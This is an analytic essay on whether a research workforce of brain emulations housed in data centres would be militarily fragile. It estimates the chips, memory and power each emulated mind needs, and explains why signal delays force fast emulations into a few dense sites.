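# How vulnerable a workforce of brain emulations in data centres would be to military attack

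## Emulated researchers and the argument that their computers make them fragile

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has made one. If somebody did, the owner could run as many copies as they could afford, all thinking faster than any living person, so a government with emulations of a few good scientists might get many years of weapons research done in one calendar year. This research would depend on data centres, which an enemy can bomb, sabotage or cut off from electricity. Nobody yet knows how much of the advantage would survive such attacks, and few people have studied the question.

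### What an emulation is and how far off it is

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, outlined the recipe in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. A laboratory scans one brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. For every type of brain cell, researchers build a mathematical model of how the cell turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes in its own state. Then they combine the scan and the cell models into a model of that whole brain. Nobody has to understand how the brain produces a thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the job to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, provided she understands the language it is in. ("Upload" is an older word for an emulation.)

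Imitating a person's output is much easier than emulating their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the language model will probably invent something, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. This difference would matter to a weapons laboratory, which wants its physicist to work on problems she has never written about.

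Researchers cannot yet emulate even a fruit fly. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. Hobbyists soon connected models based on the map to video games. Mineault (2026) examined how these demonstrations worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The model that seemed to play a rhythm game had been trained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of its visual input.

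A wiring map leaves out a lot. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain, and no one knows which biological details an emulation can safely omit. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Computing is further along. Researchers have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, though with much simplified neurons.

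That imbalance matters to anyone worried about one country getting a head start. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects a broad transition if computers are the last ingredient to arrive, and a narrow one if scanning or cell models come last. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think emulation would be safer if it came early, while slow processors would keep its effects gradual. If large computers are already available when the first good scan succeeds, the scan's owner could go from one emulated scientist to a large staff very quickly.

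### Why copies and speed would have military value

An emulation's *speedup* is how many times faster than a living person it thinks. Its *subjective time* is time as the emulation experiences it:

subjective time = calendar time × speedup

At a speedup of 10x, an emulation lives ten days in one calendar day. At 1,000x, the typical speed Hanson expects, it lives about two years and nine months. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, rounds this up to more than three years and adds that someone with three years to solve a problem will always beat someone with a day.

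"Always" is too strong. A mathematician or a programmer can work at the speed of thought, but a fatigue test on a turbine blade takes the same time however fast the researcher thinks. Hanson made a version of this point in 1994, arguing that very high speeds may not repay the cost of faster hardware where most colleagues and physical processes still run at human pace. The promise of ten years of research in one year holds best for design, code and theory.

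Copying removes a different bottleneck, because a state would have to find and train its best radar engineer only once and could then employ a thousand copies of her. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer could save an emulation when she is rested and alert, start a fresh copy from that file for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour or so, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived people.

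Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, so one engineer at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as a thousand copies of her at human speed. Either way, the employer gets a thousand engineer-days of work per calendar day. The two are still poor substitutes for each other. Copies suit work that can be divided into separate pieces, but they hardly help when each step depends on the result of the last, and only faster emulations would finish such a project much sooner.

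Shulman concluded that a single nation whose economy doubles every few weeks could quickly gain "a preponderance of economic and military power", perhaps enough to disarm everyone else. Sixteen years earlier, Hanson had seen "no clear military implications" in emulation beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. That speed is a large exception, since Shulman's argument relies on it. Hanson also thought we could infer little from emulation about whether attack or defence is cheaper. He may have missed that emulation would move a country's best researchers into data centres, which an enemy can put out of action.

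### What a data centre contains

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses large numbers of computers and the equipment to power, cool and connect them. The computers stand in racks connected by short, very fast cables. Their processors do the arithmetic, their memory holds the momentary state of whatever is running, and storage drives keep the files that must survive a loss of power. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between racks limit simulations of mammal-scale brains more than processing power does.

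The rest of the site keeps the racks running. Electricity usually arrives from the grid at high voltage, and transformers step it down. In a power cut, batteries cover the first minutes until diesel generators, if the site has them, take over. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, which pumps, chillers and fans must remove continuously, or the chips overheat and shut down. Fibre-optic cables connect the building to outside networks.

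An attacker therefore has a choice of targets, most of them easier to damage than the chips. Disabling the transformers or the cooling plant stops an emulation as surely as a direct hit on its rack, although the repairs are quite different. Human engineers can leave the laboratory during a blackout and keep thinking, on paper if necessary, whereas emulated engineers cannot think without electricity.

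### The fragility argument

The worry can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. An emulation workforce, meaning many emulations employed on research or other mental work, needs a great deal of hardware and electricity.
2. The speed that makes the workforce valuable forces that hardware into a few places.
3. Rivals can find those places and damage them.
4. The damage costs more work than defences can prevent or backups restore.

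*Conclusion:* the fragility of the computers offsets much or all of the military value of the speed.

The argument depends mostly on the computers being concentrated in a few places. A large computing requirement would not be a great weakness if the computers were spread across ten thousand basements. The reason to expect a few large sites is that signals take time to travel, and a delay too short for a person to notice would be a tedious wait for an emulation that thinks a thousand times faster. But this applies only to fast emulations that need to communicate constantly, so the fragility is partly the owner's choice. A government content with slow copies working on separate problems could scatter them, though it would give up some of the speed that made it want emulations in the first place.

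Missiles and drones struck several data centres in 2026, which shows that rivals can hit them. But the argument's conclusion depends on whether attacks take away more research than the emulations' speed adds. A workforce could lose a site every year and still do much more research than its human competitors. The outcome depends on how often attacks succeed and on the *replacement time*, the time from the loss of computing capacity until equal capacity works again.

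### Hanson's cities and Baum's bombs

The picture behind the argument comes mostly from *The Age of Em*, in which Hanson puts most emulations, or "ems", in a few dense, hot cities. They gather for much the same reason people do now, to gain from working near others, but they can meet in virtual reality without clogging the streets. In his io9 interview, he described towers packed with computer hardware, with cooling pipes filling about half of their volume. He expects the cities to stand near cold water, with Norway as a possible site for the first. Hanson also assumed that emulations would arrive while artificial intelligence was less than halfway to human ability. That now looks unlikely, but his predictions about where emulations would live do not depend on it.

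In his summary of the chapter on conflict, he predicts that big cities would bring "fewer small wars, but more big wars". He expects poverty to make emulations more inclined to war and their greater subjective age to make them less so. He writes that they need not fear death as people do, but would fear war's destruction. His main security concern is theft, because someone who steals a copy of a mind can torture it, enslave it or extract its secrets. Eckersley and Sandberg likewise tie the geopolitical danger of emulation to computer security, particularly to whether outsiders can steal processor time. In both cases the intruder wants to use the machines or the minds, and so has a reason to leave the building intact.

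One of the book's critics raised the risk of bombing in *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest essay that *Scientific American* published when the book was new. The critic was Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, according to de Neufville's *Scientific American*, a short notice from the institute. Baum was asking whether humanity should create emulations at all. He allowed that they might handle climate change and nuclear weapons better than people do, but he thought a population living in a few giant cities would be very exposed in war: "Just a few big bombs could knock out the entire population." He called the balance between these considerations murky.

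*Book Review*, a May 2016 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, makes a similar point as a joke. An emulation with only ten dollars in savings retires by running at a thousandth of human speed, which costs so little that the interest pays for it. But the rest of the world now moves far too fast for it. A big war breaks out, somebody drops a nuclear weapon on Amazon's data centres, and the retirement ends after a couple of subjective minutes.

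In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Baum (2017) questioned Hanson's claim that the economic benefits of crowding into cities would carry over to emulations. Hanson's source was a press article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum agreed that those centres are large, but said it does not follow that emulation cities would be. This also weakens Baum's own earlier objection, since a few bombs are enough only if there are only a few cities. Hanson's argument from signal delays between fast minds is a better reason to expect crowding, and the fragility argument should rest on it.

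### Minds, running capacity and work

A bomb that destroys an emulation's computer need not kill the emulation, which may be able to restart from a *saved state*, a stored file that records it as it was when the computer wrote the file. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save one at least every five subjective minutes, which at 1,000x is every 0.3 seconds. If recent files survive somewhere outside the city, the bombs have destroyed only hardware and a few moments of memory. Baum's essay counts an emulation as dead once its computer is destroyed, which is correct if all the files were in the same building.

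Hanson had already made this distinction in 1994, when he wrote that commanders of backed-up soldiers need fear only the loss of "their bodies and brains, not of their experience and skills". Shulman took it much further, imagining a power that destroys its rival in a first strike and loses 90% of its own inhabitants to the retaliation. He argues that this is no worse than everyday deletion for emulations that do not mind which of their copies survives, since the victor can replace the dead as it builds new hardware from the spoils of war. In a reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that such large groups would share values closely enough to behave this way, but he did not discuss the loss of hardware. The military damage lies in that loss, because until the new machines are running, a workforce that has lost nine tenths of its computers does roughly a tenth of its research, even if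 its members do not mind the deaths.

An attack can thus destroy three things: the minds, in the form of their saved states; the *running capacity*, meaning the working hardware, power and cooling available to run emulations at a given moment; and the work done so far. Suppose a government runs 1,000 emulated engineers at 10x speed in one data centre to design a radar. Every night the government sends their saved states to a distant vault, and it keeps a copy of the design files at a ministry.

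If a missile wrecks the cooling plant but leaves the vault and the files untouched, and repairs take three months, the government forgoes 2,500 engineer-years of work. If an intruder instead corrupts both sets of design files, the computers keep running and the engineers still remember the design well, but they have to redo the drawings and calculations. If a saboteur ruins the running copies with a faulty update to the emulation software and then erases the vault, the emulated team is gone, even though every chip still works and human engineers can read the files. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brains they record, so without the original scan data it could be impossible to restore the team.

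In practice the losses overlap, because part of any unfinished project exists only in the memories of the people working on it. If the newest usable saved states were a month old, the radar engineers would wake up without their last ten months of experience and have to relearn their own design from the files.

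## How much hardware and electricity an emulated mind needs

The low estimates imply that an emulated mind would run on 15 AI chips. The high estimates imply that it would take 20,000 or more, and that a thousand such minds would draw about half as much power as all the world's data centres did in 2025. The first premise of the fragility argument, that an emulation workforce needs a great deal of hardware and electricity, is therefore true if the high estimates are right and false if the low ones are.

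### What sets the requirement

A brain simulation keeps a few numbers for every neuron and every synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) and recalculates them, typically every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. The amount of arithmetic depends on how much biology the modellers include. The simplest common model adds up the current flowing into a neuron, lets some of it leak away, and fires the neuron when the total crosses a threshold. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the channels that carry electric charge through the cell's membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments with separate voltages, which adds more arithmetic for each compartment.

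Simulating synapses takes more hardware than simulating neurons, because a human brain has about 2,000 times as many of them. For each synapse, the simulation stores numbers such as the strength of the connection and how far recent activity has exhausted it. The program uses these numbers so often that they have to be kept in fast memory next to the processors. No chip can hold more than a small part of a brain, so thousands of chips must exchange signals at every step, and slow links between them can slow down the whole simulation.

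In their 2008 roadmap to brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimate that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second. The lowest figure is for a model that treats populations of neurons as single units, and the highest is for one that tracks proteins inside cells. The highest figure is irrelevant to military planning because a single emulation would need more than ten million billion of today's chips, so nobody could build the workforce. The remaining range is still very wide, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirement "radically uncertain" even now.

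Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) worked out two reference models to get more concrete estimates, one with the simplest neurons and one with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that tire and recover. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, gives the requirements for a human-scale simulation as about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes) of memory. Simulating a mouse brain takes about a thousandth of both.

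Neither reference model includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses through which a brain forms memories. An emulated physicist built to these specifications could not remember today's results tomorrow, so she would be useless for research. The models also leave out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions, and the many brain cells that are not neurons. Adding any of these would require more hardware and electricity.

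### From 10¹⁹ operations to 20,000 chips

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, extends the calculation to the number of chips needed and their cost in dollars. Its author used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for much of the arithmetic and writing, and labels the appendices, which contain the full calculations, as Claude's. The numbers therefore need checking, and most of them hold up.

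The essay starts from the more detailed of the two reference models, with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Updating one synapse takes about 8 operations, and the simulation does this 10,000 times a second:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 updates per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The neurons add only 2% to this. The essay counts hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip introduced in 2022. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ of the required operations per second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 H100s. The chip's advertised peak is about fifteen times higher, but it reaches that peak only when multiplying dense tables of numbers, as AI models do, and a brain's connections are too scattered for this. Zanichelli and colleagues used the higher peak when they judged a human emulation to be within reach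 of xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, so their comparison was too generous.

Fetching data from memory requires more chips than the arithmetic does. Reading every synapse 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes per second, which raises the number of chips needed to between 400,000 and 1,000,000. Adding long-term plasticity, so that the emulation can learn, roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory required.

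However, neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the synapse updates change nothing important. An *event-driven* simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating all the change since the last signal at once. This takes about 100 operations per signal. At one signal per second, the synapse needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction.

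According to the essay, the simulation as a whole would probably gain only 10 to 50 times in practice, because graphics chips are slow at fetching scattered data, the chips must message each other about every signal, and the neurons still need an update at every step. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces the requirement by roughly another factor of two. Together these efficiencies bring it down to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second.

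The essay seems to count the 16-bit saving twice, first by halving the operations and then by doubling each chip's assumed speed. Correcting this raises the number of chips the middle case needs for arithmetic from 5,000 to about 9,000. The total doesn't change, because arithmetic is no longer the limit.

The limit is memory. An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but the computer still has to store it. With plasticity included, the state of one mind comes to between 3 and 5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The table in the essay's appendix gives three cases:

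| Assumption about weak synapses | Memory for one mind | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | about 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Delete a moderate share | about 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Delete most of them | about 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The essay's central estimate of 20,000 chips depends on deleting a large share of the brain's weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works properly after that, so 40,000 chips may be a safer estimate. If the plasticity data need 32-bit precision, the memory required grows to about 4.5 petabytes, which would take 56,000 chips to hold.

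More biological detail could require far more computing power than this. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 instead of five, the neurons, which accounted for little of the computation in the initial estimate, would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. One mind would then need some 230,000 H100s, even with 16-bit arithmetic.

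Real simulations fall far short of all these figures. The largest one the essay cites, from 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at about 1/120 of the brain's speed. This does not refute the estimate, because the simulation used immature software and not all the efficiencies described above, but nobody has yet achieved those efficiencies at anything like this scale.

### What a mind costs per hour

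Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulated engineer would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional by the essay's estimate. The same chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so a government would need a strong reason to want that particular engineer.

A mind limited by memory leaves much of its chips' arithmetic capacity idle, so by the essay's estimate the same 20,000 chips could run it at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, an hour of the engineer's subjective time costs $8,000. By Hanson's rule, she would cost as much as five copies running at human speed. On the essay's numbers she costs a fifth as much, because she needs only one set of memory and the copies need five. Up to about 5x, an owner short of hardware would therefore do better to speed up one emulation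 than to run more copies.

### Matching a brain's abilities with far less

People discussing brains and computers often cite a much lower number, 10¹⁵ operations per second. Joe Carlsmith, in research for the foundation Open Philanthropy, concluded that this is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He put the probability that more than 10²¹ are needed at below 10%.

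Carlsmith based his main range on an estimate of how many signals cross the brain's synapses. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He argues that the same range covers the computation that determines when neurons fire, and probably learning. He also scaled up computer models of the retina. The more recent models gave higher numbers, 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, which he treated as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

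Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. That software need not emulate anyone, so a machine that met his standard might design an excellent radar without having any engineer's memories.

The low number still matters because an owner might use it as a target. After making one expensive emulation, a laboratory could use distillation, which means training a smaller AI model to imitate it. According to the essay, this might work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but probably wouldn't capture how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months. That would be a problem for weapons research, which takes months. A government might accept the loss if the copy stayed good at physics, but the copy would then be closer to an ordinary AI system than to an emulated physicist.

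### A thousand researchers

In the *high case*, a government that wanted 1,000 emulated researchers would need 20,000 H100s for each one, which is the essay's central estimate. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server power and cooling, one mind needs 28 megawatts and the whole team needs 28 gigawatts.

According to the International Energy Agency, the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The team would draw half of that. It would also occupy 20 million AI chips, half the world stock projected in the essay for the end of 2026, based on a published forecast. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost $350 billion a year. If nobody can safely delete the weak synapses, the team's electricity use, chip count and rent would all double.

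No existing site could hold such a team. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 is second, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is third, at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases the site estimates partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The estimates exclude the power used for cooling, which adds roughly a fifth at an Amazon site.

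With cooling, New Carlisle could power about 44 of the high-case minds, and the full team would need 23 sites of that size. Even the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would hold fewer than a hundred minds when it reaches its full 2,263 megawatts, which Epoch AI expects in 2028. (The assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip looks about right. Epoch AI's power estimates for New Carlisle and Colossus 2, divided by the computing capacity that Epoch AI projected for the two sites in mid-2026, come to roughly 1.5 and 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent with cooling.)

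In the *low case*, each researcher needs only Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second. That takes about 15 H100s and 21 kilowatts, and costs about $30 an hour, much less than a human professional. The whole team needs 15,000 chips and 21 megawatts, which one modest building could accommodate. Epoch AI aims to cover sites that will reach about 100 megawatts and says smaller ones are harder to find.

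The low case also depends on an emulation needing far less memory. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes between them, about what Zanichelli and colleagues allow for a mouse. The essay's central estimate for a human mind is nearly 1,700 times as much. If an emulation needed only 10¹⁵ operations per second but still had to store 2 petabytes of synapses in fast memory, it would still need 20,000 chips, most of them nearly idle. Carlsmith deliberately left memory out of his estimate, so it gives little support to the 21-megawatt building unless the memory requirement falls too.

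### What later chips would change

A government that builds an emulation workforce will probably not use H100s. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* quotes Maximilian Schons, one of the leaders of the 2025 report, guessing that the first human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s, with a margin of error of 20 to 50 years. Chips should be far better by then, but they have been improving unevenly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory speed 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. If these trends lasted another twenty years, arithmetic would become almost 60,000 times faster, memory about 110 times and links only about 29 times.

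Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing power. Between Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024, processing power rose 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes would already hold one complete mind, or two after moderate deletion of synapses, but it might not be able to run them at human speed. Machines designed for emulation could have fewer processors and more memory per chip. Cheap memory would probably be too slow, since even an event-driven simulation has to fetch tens of petabytes of scattered data per second.

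Data centres are growing faster than chips are improving. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, enough to run 5 minds and 38 minds respectively in the high case. Epoch AI projects that the largest site will have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, enough for 185 minds in the same case. These counts may overstate how many minds later sites could run, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent by peak performance, and memory matters more for an emulation.

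Progress in hardware could make the team more vulnerable before making it safer. At 28 gigawatts, the team would need twenty or more enormous sites. Nobody could hide or move them, but an enemy would have to hit many to stop most of the work. If the power needed per mind fell 25-fold, the whole team would fit into one site about the size of New Carlisle, and the owner would be tempted to put it there. At 21 megawatts, the team would be a small target, and the owner could afford a second set of machines in another town.

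The premise therefore holds for expensive emulations, which make huge, immobile targets, but not for a fixed number of cheap ones. However, a government that could run a researcher for $30 an hour might run many more than a thousand. A million would draw 21 gigawatts, nearly as much as the thousand expensive ones, although the loss of one building would then remove a much smaller share of the government's researchers.

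## Why faster minds must be housed closer together

According to the fragility argument, a government that needs twenty large sites for fast emulations would have to build them close together rather than in twenty provinces, because signals between computers take time to travel. Light covers about 200 metres of optical fibre in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and the faster an emulation thinks, the shorter the delays between its computers must be. The limit is much tighter for computers that run parts of the same mind than for computers that run two emulations working together.

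### The distance limit inside one mind

The computers that share a brain simulation work in step. They advance every neuron by 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, tell each other which neurons have fired, and move on to the next step. At human speed they have 100 microseconds for all this. At a speedup of N they have less:

time per step = 100 / N microseconds

A signal that has to arrive within one step can therefore cross at most 20/N kilometres of fibre. That is 20 km at 1x, 4 km at 5x, 200 metres at 100x and 20 metres at 1,000x. Laser or radio signals through air travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, which is practically the maximum speed for any signal, and would extend the limit at 1,000x to 30 metres.

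The simulation can't simply let signals arrive late. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) reviews evidence that delays along nerves shape the brain's rhythms and travelling waves, and that changing these delays can change the whole pattern of activity. An emulation with extra delays might think differently from the person it copies, or not work at all.

Switches also add delay. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 18,432 machines of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A single hop through LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, about as long as light takes to travel through 210 metres of fibre. At 100x, a whole step lasts one microsecond, so a message would arrive late even if the two machines stood next to each other.

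### Using the slowness of nerves

Signals take time to travel between neurons in a real brain, and a simulation can use that delay to send data between its computers. If the shortest delay between any two neurons in the model is 1 millisecond and each step of the simulation covers 0.1 milliseconds, no neuron can affect another for ten steps. The computers can therefore calculate ten steps separately and then exchange all their signals at once. The widely used simulator NEST does this, according to *Closed-loop coupling of both physiological spindle model and spinal pathways*, a paper on human reaching movements. The computers can then be ten times farther apart than if they exchanged signals after every step, up to 200 km at 1x speed and 200 metres at 1,000x.

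The whole millisecond isn't available for the signals to travel, because the computers also need time for ten steps of arithmetic. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* describes a way to overlap the two. The machines exchange signals at intervals of half the shortest delay, and the signals from one interval travel while the machines calculate the next. If the shortest delay is 1 millisecond, the signals have half a millisecond of brain time to travel, which at 1,000x is enough for 100 metres of fibre.

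More biological detail can cancel the gain. *Asynchronous Branch-Parallel Simulation of Detailed Neuron Models* uses a model whose shortest delay is only about 0.1 milliseconds, so the computers would again have to communicate at every step. If an emulated physicist needs neurons this detailed, the distance limit at 1,000x speed returns to 20 metres.

The owner could still put neurons with short connections on the same machine and use long cables only for slow nerves. In the LineShine simulation, Feng and colleagues found an average delay of 76 steps and a shortest delay of one step. Their software sends urgent signals first and the rest when the network has room. If every nerve between two halves of a brain took at least 5 milliseconds to carry a signal, the halves could be up to 1,000 km apart at human speed and 1 km apart at 1,000x. There would be little point in splitting a mind this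 way, since the whole mind would stop if either half lost power.

Another method, used in *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), is to let each machine run several steps ahead as if no late signals were coming. When one arrives, the machine returns the affected neurons to an earlier saved state and recalculates them. Neurons fire rarely enough to keep the corrections manageable. In simulations of a marmoset's brain on up to 174 machines, the method was at most 1.4 times faster than the software it builds on. Those machines were all in one cluster, and longer cables would make more signals late and so require more recalculation.

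### Why today's machines would reach only about 5x

The estimate of 5x comes from the 2026 essay that estimated one mind would need 20,000 chips. Each chip would simulate 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to advance them by one step. At 5x, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for synapses and communication. At 10x, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons' arithmetic alone. Above 100x, each step would have to finish in less than the roughly one microsecond a message takes to cross the network and return, so according to the essay, such speeds are impossible however many chips are added.

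The obstacle to running at 10x speed is mostly money. With 40,000 chips, each would simulate half as many neurons and finish each step in under 6 microseconds. The objection to 100x speed is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the chips communicating at every step. If they communicated once per millisecond of brain time, they would have 10 microseconds between exchanges, but the neurons' arithmetic would still require about 230,000 chips.

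Even 5x may be optimistic, since the 11 microseconds assume 16-bit arithmetic and neurons close to firing need more precision, according to the essay. At 32 bits the neurons would take 22 microseconds and the limit would be about 4.5x. Zanichelli and colleagues gave no figure for the network a human emulation needs, which depends on how the machines are set up and on accurate wiring maps.

Simulations of small pieces of brain have run much faster. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews years of work on one model of the roughly 100,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex. A set of 35 linked boards with reprogrammable chips ran it at 20x. A leading program for graphics chips can't get much beyond 10x, because it has to launch four tasks on the chip at every time step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The fastest system, at 10,000x, used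 analogue circuits that behave like neurons, but it was a single silicon wafer holding only a reduced version of the model.

Larger models are far slower. In *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* (2022), Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues simulated 4.1 million neurons of a monkey's visual system on 32 graphics chips, which exchanged signals after every simulation step. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) reported that simulating one second of activity in the same model still took about 15 seconds.

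Adding machines gives each one less to calculate but doesn't make the messages between them travel faster. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) found that in recent versions of NEST, communication increasingly becomes the bottleneck as the number of machines grows. When the LineShine researchers simulated half a brain, they kept 93% of the ideal gain in speed with 9,216 machines but only 71% with 18,432, because the machines no longer had enough arithmetic to do while messages were in transit.

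Very fast minds will therefore need much better hardware than exists now. By the essay's figures, simulating the neurons alone of one mind at 1,000x would take more than two million H100s. These would draw about 3 gigawatts, three times as much as the computers at today's largest site, and could be no more than a few hundred metres apart. Better chips would need less space and power, but they would not increase the distance light can travel in one step of the simulation.

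### Conversations between minds

So far the limit only requires each mind to be compact. A thousand fast minds could still occupy a thousand buildings in different towns, provided their work didn't suffer. Whether it would suffer depends on how long colleagues have to wait for each other's answers:

subjective delay = speedup × 2 × distance / 200,000 km per second

A round trip between sites 1,000 km apart by fibre takes 10 milliseconds. An emulation running at 5x human speed experiences this as 0.05 seconds and probably wouldn't notice. At 1,000x, it is a 10-second silence after every question. People in conversation typically leave gaps of about 0.2 seconds between turns, so a longer delay would probably start to feel awkward. If a team will accept a delay of at most 0.2 subjective seconds, the maximum distance between its members is 20,000 km divided by their speedup.

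| Speedup | Within one mind, signals exchanged every 0.1 ms of brain time | Within one mind, signals exchanged every 1 ms | Between colleagues in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 20 km | 200 km | 20,000 km |
| 5x | 4 km | 40 km | 4,000 km |
| 100x | 200 m | 2 km | 200 km |
| 1,000x | 20 m | 200 m | 20 km |

These distances are upper limits, since cables take detours and every switch adds a little delay. With a realistic cable route, a team running at 5x speed might span 2,500 or 3,000 km instead of 4,000.

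Written work is much less sensitive to distance. A round trip between opposite sides of the Earth takes only about 0.2 seconds, which feels like a little over three minutes to a mind running at 1,000x. Human scientists write papers together by email with far longer gaps between replies. A very fast workforce spread around the world could still exchange drafts, code and test results, but distant colleagues couldn't hold a live discussion.

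### How much dense cities are worth

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that telephones and email have not reduced the advantages of living close together, and that electronic contact has usually made personal visits more valuable. According to the research he cites, people in a city twice as large are on average 10% more productive and produce 21% more patents each, although they also suffer more crime, disease and traffic. He expects the incentive to cluster to be especially strong for fast emulations, which could notice delays across a single city. This is consistent with the table, where the limit for conversation at 1,000x is 20 km, about the width of a large city.

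His other argument, from a 2015 Angle Journal article on emulation economies, is weaker. The article predicts a few dense cities partly because commuting would be so easy. Easy commuting removes an obstacle to large cities but gives no one a reason to move there. Emulations running at 5x human speed could meet in a virtual office from opposite ends of a continent.

The productivity figure gives a rough idea of what a government would lose by splitting up its researchers. Dividing one city's workforce among eight equal cities halves the city's size three times, and if each halving undoes a 10% gain, output per worker falls by about a quarter. The true loss is probably smaller because, as Hanson notes, big cities owe part of their advantage to the better workers they attract. A government that employs copies of the same few engineers would have equally good workers in every city, so it wouldn't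 lose that part of the advantage.

The government also doesn't have to run emulations at Hanson's speed. He told io9 that he expects minds to become inflexible after perhaps a few centuries of experience, and he gets 1,000x by fitting a whole career into the time the economy takes to double. A weapons laboratory doesn't need to fit careers into that time, so it could run more copies at a lower speed whenever the work can be divided well among them.

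### Cheap power and shared staff

Owners also have reasons to house slow minds together, but these are financial. A mind that needs 28 megawatts is expensive to run, so its owner will look for cheap electricity and cold water or air, and few places offer both. Once the owner has paid for a high-voltage connection, a cooling plant and a security fence, adding another hall costs less than building elsewhere. The same technicians and spare parts can serve all the halls, and when one emulated engineer is asleep, another can run on her chips.

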